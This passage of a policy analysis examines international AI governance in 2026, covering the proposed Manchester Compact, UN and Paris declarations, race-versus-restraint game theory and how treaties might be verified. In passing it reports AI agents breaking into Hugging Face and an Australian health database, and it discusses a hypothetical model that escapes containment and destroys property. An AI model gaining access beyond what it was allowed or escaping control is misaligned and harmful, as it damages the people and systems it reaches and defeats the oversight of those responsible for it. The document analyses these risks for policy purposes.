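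AISI is part of the government, which funds it, so it has some interest in telling ministers that its subject is urgent. But it calls its main conclusion highly uncertain, which an institute that wanted to exaggerate would be unlikely to do. In its guide, it also gives reasons why progress could slow down.

### The argument from a tipping point

Burnham gave his warning to the Liaison Committee, a group of committee chairs that questions the prime minister. He read out AISI's conclusion, including the words "highly uncertain". He also said in effect that the outlook was "not all doom" and that he did not wish to be alarmist, much as Sunak had in 2023. The Prime Minister's Office's press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), leaves out AISI's statement of uncertainty. It says at one point that "we could be approaching" development with little or no human involvement, but it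 also quotes Burnham as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

Burnham argues, roughly, that AI is taking over more of the work of building AI, and at some point may improve itself without human direction, in ways that people cannot fully understand or be sure of controlling. Governments will find it much harder to impose rules after that point, he argues, so they should agree on them before it. This argument requires only a reasonable chance that control will be harder to establish later. It does not depend on an estimate of the chance of extinction, a word that his written statement does not use.

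It assumes that a tipping point exists, which depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than research becomes harder. In an invented example, each generation of models doubles the speed of research, and the first generation takes 12 months to build. If each later generation takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the next two take 9 months and about 7 months, and progress accelerates. If each takes 2.5 times as much work, they take 15 months and about 19 months, and progress slows even though AI is doing a growing share of the research. Nobody has measured the speedup or the growing difficulty well enough to know which case is more realistic.

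Even in the slower case, people could lose track of how their systems work. AISI points out that as AI does more of the research, each generation of models has more influence on the next. A flaw that no person noticed could pass from one model to its successors even without any sudden acceleration, which is a good reason to keep people involved in the research.

Some of the evidence that Burnham gave MPs concerned people misusing AI rather than losing control of it. A cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and he said that its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI. The National Cyber Security Centre had received reports of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, though part of the increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. An AI that helps people attack a ministry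 is doing what they want, so such attacks are a reason to spend money on computer security but not evidence that AI will escape control.

Burnham had also widened his account of who was in danger, moving in securitization theory's terms from protecting the state towards protecting humanity. In September he spoke of national security. In November he said that the world was approaching the tipping point, and that nations must "urgently come together" behind the principle that humans always keep control. He had better support for this claim than the leaders of 2023, who relied heavily on companies and individual scientists, because his own government's specialists had briefed him in writing. He had also spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that weekend. In response, however, he asked mostly for ordinary diplomacy.

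### The four guardrails of the Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20, under Britain's presidency, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI based on four guardrails. Twelve days earlier, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. Most of these gaps fall under one of the four guardrails, although the committee was not responding to the Compact.

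| Guardrail in the proposed Compact | What the committee found missing in Britain |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and intervene | Controls on training and internal use, enforceable containment, and a power to stop deployment |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Compulsory incident reports and enough protection for whistleblowers |
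| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | A legal right of access to models, and independent verification of safety claims |
| AI serves science, medicine and the public, and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights |

The first guardrail is the most demanding. Burnham says that humans must *always* keep control. AISI says there is no reliable evidence that today's techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. If both statements are accepted and the first is treated as a rule for developers, no company may build such a system until that evidence exists. This is the strong form of the precautionary principle, and in practice it would be close to what Sobel proposed. Burnham avoids this conclusion by treating human control as a principle for governments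 to support, without saying what developers must do when they cannot show that they have control.

The second guardrail has a similar gap, because "quick" sets no specific deadline, unlike the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53. The third requires independent experts to have access to the models they check, and AISI has only the access that companies choose to give it. According to AJ Bell, the Financial Times had reported in September that Anthropic was withholding its latest model from the institute.

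The fourth is so broad that almost any government could claim to meet it already. It also adds the benefits of AI to an agreement about its dangers, which may make the Compact more attractive to countries that want medicine and growth from AI more than they fear losing control of it.

AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Those details will matter more than the guardrails, because a standard could specify how testers should look for deception, what result would count as a failure and who should be told, or it could specify only that developers should use appropriate methods.

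### The money, the new committee and growth

Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". The same ministers will therefore both promote the technology and restrain it. A prime minister can settle disputes between growth and security departments that would otherwise go on for months, but the public may never learn how much safety the government gave up for growth, or the reverse. China's leaders have similar discretion under their doctrine of coordinating development and security.

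The most recent Budget provided £500 million, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The money is for testing frontier AI, building cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office does not break down the total by purpose, so the share for preventing loss of control could be small.

Even the full £700 million is cheap by the methods that safety regulators use. At £2 million a life, Britain's 68 million people are worth £136 trillion. The spending would therefore be justified if it lowered the chance that all of them die by about five in a million, even without counting any ordinary cyberattacks it prevented. Nobody can show that it will achieve even that reduction, but a minister does not need to believe that the risk of extinction is large to approve it.

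Burnham also said that AI could transform healthcare, create good jobs and drive growth. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that safety rules would themselves help growth, because businesses and the public will not adopt AI they do not trust. It cited OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. The committee valued the higher figure at up to £38 billion in extra annual output, which implies about £12 billion for the lower one.

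The claim about trust is convenient for a government that wants both growth and safety, but people often use technology they distrust, and the estimates do not show how much growth would depend on new rules. New rules could be justified without that claim. A British law on tests and incident reports that cost 1 percent of the higher estimate, or £380 million a year, would be worth having if it lowered the yearly risk to everyone in Britain by about three in a million. It is uncertain whether a British law would lower the risk at all, because companies build most frontier models elsewhere.

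### Why an agreement comes before a law

Burnham's November 30 statement calls for urgent international agreement but does not mention a dedicated British AI bill or explain why one should wait. Britain's position suggests two possible reasons for waiting.

British law has limited reach because, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes, American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction. A British ban on superintelligence could therefore leave the danger almost unchanged. It would have some effect on Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but DeepMind's American parent company could move the work abroad. Chinese developers also publish the weights of many models, which anyone in Britain can then download and run.

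Ministers may also fear that new legal duties would make companies less willing to cooperate with AISI, whose influence depends partly on access to their models. This reason is weaker now that Anthropic has reportedly withheld a model, because if companies can refuse access without a law, the government loses less by making access compulsory, at least for models they want to sell in Britain. Washington might still stop American companies from sharing unreleased models with a foreign institute, and British law could not overrule it.

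Neither reason means that a law has to wait. The government could pass a modest law while it negotiates, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in effect recommends. The committee wants specific legislation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, rights for people affected by AI, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, and argues that none of these would be enough alone. The largest developers already have to report certain incidents in Europe and California. A British duty to send similar reports to AISI would add little work, and it could give Burnham a working example to show other governments.

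Delay also matters, judging by AISI's figures. The G20 leaders will not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will grow more than fivefold by then. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for that summit, but the only fixed step on frontier models that he announced for the period before it was the publication of AISI's standards.

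### Precaution without obligation

Burnham's critics can therefore argue that he called the danger urgent but did not require any AI developer to act on it. He "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had already explained that voluntary cooperation is not enough, because it does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an incident, and does not settle what happens if AISI thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another committee asked ministers, in correspondence published by UK Parliament, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

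If the hypothetical company whose model escaped and destroyed $700 million of property had been British, no law written for frontier AI would have required it to test the model, keep it contained or report the escape. AISI might have found the danger in advance, but only if the company had invited it to examine the model.

The government can answer that it is making binding law where the evidence is clearest and where it can enforce the rules. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make data centres, IT companies and providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that break the rules. In the hypothetical case, some of the firms the model attacked would have to report the damage quickly, whether or not they knew that AI had caused it. Officials could then warn others and perhaps trace the model.

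Requiring victims such as hospitals to report an attack within a day would help after a model escapes, but the rule leaves the developer free to say nothing. It therefore collects information from the people who have the least, since the developer is the first to know that its model has escaped and may know how it did so.

Ministers have a better answer to those who want a ban. AISI is highly uncertain about its forecast, and a ban that covered only Britain would have definite disadvantages and might not reduce the risk. An international agreement could reduce the risk much more if the countries with the leading developers joined it. But AISI's uncertainty is not a reason to reject a duty to report incidents or to let AISI test a model, because both measures would produce the evidence that AISI lacks. The September refusal was a response to Sobel's proposed ban, and Burnham has not yet responded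 to the committees that asked for these smaller duties.

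## Who seeks international limits in 2026 and who refuses

Burnham was one of many leaders who wanted an international agreement on AI. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements, compared with five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Days before the session, António Guterres named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. In 2023 he had instead attributed the warning about AI to the people who build it.

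On September 21, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Finland and Norway led the initiative, and Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore were among those that joined. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders ask companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain levels of capability. They do not say what states should do once convened. The United States, China, France and Britain were not on the list of signatories published that day.

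### The Security Council meeting

On September 23, France, which held the Security Council presidency that month, convened the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France argued that AI was the Council's business because it makes expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to misuse.

Dario Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", and Sam Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei proposed cooperation in three areas, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists:

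- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons;
- systems for evaluating frontier models and verifying that states keep their commitments;
- common tests for loss of control and misuse, with notice of incidents that matter for global security.

Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align and monitor them and keep them safe. This is the strong form of the precautionary principle. If AISI's later assessment of current safety techniques is right, Altman's rule would forbid OpenAI from building much more capable systems for now. He asked governments for much less, mainly common standards and fast incident reporting.

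Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted developers to be required to share full records of what their agents do, but he warned that fear and science fiction should not drive decisions about AI. At the same meeting, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, mentioned the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. According to Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026), Delangue said his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. A drawback of precaution is that safeguards that stop a model from helping attackers can also stop it from helping their victims.

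The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments should listen to the companies "because they are right". Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, replied that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development or to constrain it with new global structures. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity but warned against a technological "clique" that forced other countries to take sides. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language account.

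The executives had made their claim about human survival to the UN Security Council, whose decisions can bind every UN member, but at least two of its five veto-holding members, the United States and Russia, rejected international controls. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump even with Xi. Trump was unusual in dismissing the danger, but Russia also refused to let an international body control AI.

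### The Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron tried a smaller group, hosting about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on November 9, most of them by video. Some of them signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), with a list published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI, one of the ten companies.

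The United States did not sign the Paris Call, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering both misuse and loss of control. They agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format so that people can compare them. They also want rapid alerts about serious incidents, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers agreed to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but only in ways consistent with their existing practices, so a company that already limits outsiders' access could probably keep doing so.

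The most specific promise is that developers will be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This improves on many AI laws, which deal poorly with internal use. But like the shutdown rule in California's vetoed bill, it would not stop copies that had already escaped.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits. In Seoul in 2024, companies at least promised to set their own limits and to stop if they could not stay within them. The Paris signatories promised to be able to stop a model, but did not commit to stopping it under any particular condition. A limit would have been harder to agree on, and OpenAI or Microsoft might have refused to sign if Macron had insisted on one. Whether he was right to leave it out depends on whether the common evaluations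 ever produce a limit.

### Guterres's deadline

On November 23, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres urged UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He also wanted openness about near misses as well as serious incidents. Governments could learn a good deal from near misses because they are common and survivable.

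The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. The comparison supports his case for oversight better than it supports his timetable, because regulators of aircraft and medicines learned from many accidents over decades, and governments often acted separately before agreeing on common rules.

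Guterres will not be in office to enforce the deadline because he is stepping down after a decade (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). His successor will have to persuade the governments that refused Guterres. The year ends at about the time G20 leaders will meet under Britain's presidency to consider the Manchester Compact. Negotiators could use one text for both, but a government that wanted to delay could tell each forum to wait for the other.

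### What governments stand to gain and lose

A limit on frontier training would fall heavily on the United States, because most of the leading developers are American. Its officials have instead offered other governments a share in the technology. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and urged countries to seek "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies. He advised them against trying to build every part of the supply chain at home. A country that took this advice would probably keep buying American chips and models.

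China also has leading companies, but it is behind the United States. A limit that held every country at its present level would stop the American lead from growing but would also make it permanent. Beijing doesn't have to decide whether to accept such a limit while Washington refuses all limits. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. China would have more influence there than in a group of Western states, and it could veto anything the Security Council tried to impose.

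Countries that mainly buy frontier AI have less to lose from limits on training it. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, signed the Finnish and Norwegian declaration and wrote that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). Singapore cannot stop a foreign developer from losing control of a model, but it would suffer the consequences. It also wants AI's benefits, so Wong called for involving more countries and did not propose a halt.

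Australia's interest is more immediate. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. Australia could hardly have prevented this by regulating its own developers. An international duty to report incidents would give Australia earlier warning at little cost to its economy.

Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados reported that participants in the November summit wanted an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. She also thought every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Those aims conflict if a common limit restricts what a country may build. But Barbados is unlikely to train a frontier model soon, so it can support strict limits on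 such models as long as it can still get ordinary AI. Participants proposed regional pools of computing power for poorer countries, which would help give them that access.

France and Canada hope to host more of the industry. Mistral is French and Cohere is Canadian, and both signed the Paris Call. A limit on only the most capable models would first affect their larger American competitors, while a limit that included smaller models would affect Mistral and Cohere too. Macron and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, therefore have a commercial reason to prefer narrow limits and common tests that help customers trust French and Canadian companies. Canada also has a strong community of safety researchers around Yoshua Bengio, so its position is not simply commercial.

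EU leaders had the interests of both buyers and hosts when they held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on November 13. Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned to build seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, and needed at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). She had signed the declaration on human control two months earlier.

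The two positions are compatible, because a continent that depends on foreign models has little say over their safety. The US government had also shown in June that it could cut foreigners off from a leading American model, so Europeans had good reason to want their own. But if Europe trained frontier models, it would become another competitor in the race. Any limit would then burden Europe too, and its leaders might be less willing to support one.

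### Slow down or race

For the United States and China, the choice depends heavily on what the other will do. The table compares two cases with invented payoffs for two rival states. In the first, used earlier, each state that races adds 8 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, which lowers both states' payoffs by 1.6. In the second, milder case, each state that races adds 4 points, which lowers both payoffs by 0.8.

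| This state | Its rival | Payoff to this state if each racer adds 4 points | Payoff to this state if each racer adds 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| slows | slows | 3 | 3 |
| races | slows | 4 − 0.8 = 3.2 | 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 |
| slows | races | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 0 − 1.6 = −1.6 |
| races | races | 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 | 2 − 3.2 = −1.2 |

If leading is worth 4 points, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 3.2 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, and 0.4 instead of −0.8 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 0.4 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, so neither state can rely on the other's promise to slow down.

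At 8 points, as before, each state should do whatever it expects its rival to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may leave to chase a hare. Each hunter would rather stay if the others do, but doesn't want to be the only one left waiting.

With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once each racer adds more than 5 points of risk. Above 10 points, a state should slow down whatever its rival does.

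Leaders use survival framing to try to move governments from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. A leader who warns that AI threatens everyone is telling rivals that racing is more dangerous than they think, and that even the winner would lose. Rivals who believe this can accept a limit without being generous or trusting in world government, because each will want to slow down for its own sake as long as the others do.

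Mutual restraint requires both governments to believe that racing is too dangerous. If one thinks that each racer adds 8 points of risk and the other thinks 4, the less worried one will race whatever the other does, and the more worried one, knowing this, should race as well. Trump repeated at the General Assembly that warnings about AI safety were a hoax, according to AsiaOne. If he meant it, Xi's stated concern could not produce mutual restraint, even if it was sincere.

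Race framing also makes cooperation harder in the stag hunt. If falling behind means conquest, the state left behind gets −5 instead of 0, before subtracting the risk of catastrophe. At 8 points of risk, both states still prefer mutual restraint, but each now has to be more than 90 percent sure that its rival will slow down before it should do the same, up from 40 percent in the original version. An American official can therefore fear losing control as much as Bengio does and still favour racing because they doubt that China will slow down.

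The political scientist Sarah Kreps told ABC News after the September summit that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that both have also said AI is valuable for competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Companies face the same problem. When Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic that month, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

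### What verification would have to show

A state that plans to race ahead on AI can still call for restraint, so each government needs a way to check what the other is doing. What that check must achieve depends on the incentives each government faces.

In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections have to deter cheating, and fear of losing control makes even poor inspections useful. Suppose that both states have agreed to slow down and that either will immediately race if it catches the other racing. With 4 points of risk for each racer, a state that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody notices and 0.4 if inspectors catch it early, while an honest state gets 3. Cheating becomes the worse choice on average once the chance of being caught exceeds 0.2 ÷ 2.8, or about 7 percent. If racing carried no risk of catastrophe, a cheating state would get 4 or 2, and inspectors would have to catch more than half of all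 cheating.

In the stag hunt, verification has to reassure. Suppose that a government thinks its rival is only 30 percent likely to slow down, and that inspectors would detect a racing rival half the time. If they find nothing, the estimate rises to

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 46 percent.

That is above the 40 percent needed, so the government should slow down. But a government that fears its rival more needs better inspections. If it believes that falling behind means conquest, the threshold rises to 90 percent, and inspectors would have to detect a racing rival more than 95 percent of the time.

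No such system exists for AI. The Finnish and Norwegian declaration mentions verification only as a task for an institution that states might explore, and Guterres has called for common methods to verify risks. The French and Dutch texts of the Paris Call list verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian text omits it. The difference may only reflect an earlier draft, and none of the three texts describes how inspectors would work.

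Most of the testing that governments discuss would show what a model can do, but not whether its developer is training a more dangerous one elsewhere. To check that, inspectors would have to look for large training runs, probably by counting advanced chips and monitoring how data centres use them. Developers could get around a chip count by finding training methods that need fewer chips. They might also claim to be running an existing model for customers while training a new one, so inspectors would need records of the computing work as well as the hardware.

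Each government would also have to let inspectors from a rival or an international body near some of its most valuable secrets. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree whether controls or disarmament should come first, and a similar dispute is likely over AI. The American-Chinese channel for AI incidents would be a modest start, since each government could learn something about the other's intentions from an honest report, but the channel would not reveal a hidden training run.

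### A coalition without the United States and China

Many governments that want limits cannot wait for the two main rivals to trust each other. The best argument for acting without the two is that their companies want foreign customers. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, calls on every country to license AI companies and exclude those that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Singapore could do little alone, since a developer might leave its market, but leaving Europe, Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia together would be much harder. If these governments accepted each other's tests, a developer would also have only one set of rules to meet.

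They could also apply pressure through the supply of chips. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese firms supply essential materials and equipment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call even though the US government did not, so companies may accept rules that their government rejects. If the coalition had working tests and trained inspectors by the time Trump leaves office, his successor could join it.

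The best argument against relying on a coalition is that the most dangerous models may never be sold in its markets. A company could use a model internally to develop more capable successors without foreign customers seeing anything until the work was done. The coalition's officials cannot inspect a laboratory in California or Hangzhou. If its members cut off chip equipment to compel cooperation, the United States could retaliate against those that depend on it for defence, and the Dutch equipment maker ASML relies on American parts.

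A strict coalition might also exclude careful developers along with careless ones, or lose access to models that its own hospitals and cyber defenders need. Its members disagree about how much they would give up, because some want to host the industry they would be restricting. In the game described above, restraint by a third group of states changes the two main rivals' incentives almost not at all.

 

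A coalition that banned frontier training would mostly ban work that its members do not do. But tests and incident reports can be worth having even if they remove only a little of the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 1 percent, that half of it comes from models sold in the coalition's markets, and that common tests remove a tenth of that half. The total risk falls by 0.05 percentage points. For 600 million people, that is equivalent to preventing 300,000 deaths, which is far more than enough to justify a testing programme, though 95 percent of the risk would remain.

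The coalition could reduce the remaining danger mainly by developing inspection methods that Washington and Beijing might later accept, since neither is likely to trust the other's methods. Singapore, Canada or Norway could first test these methods on their own data centres, where a failed inspection would waste some money and cause embarrassment but would not start a race.
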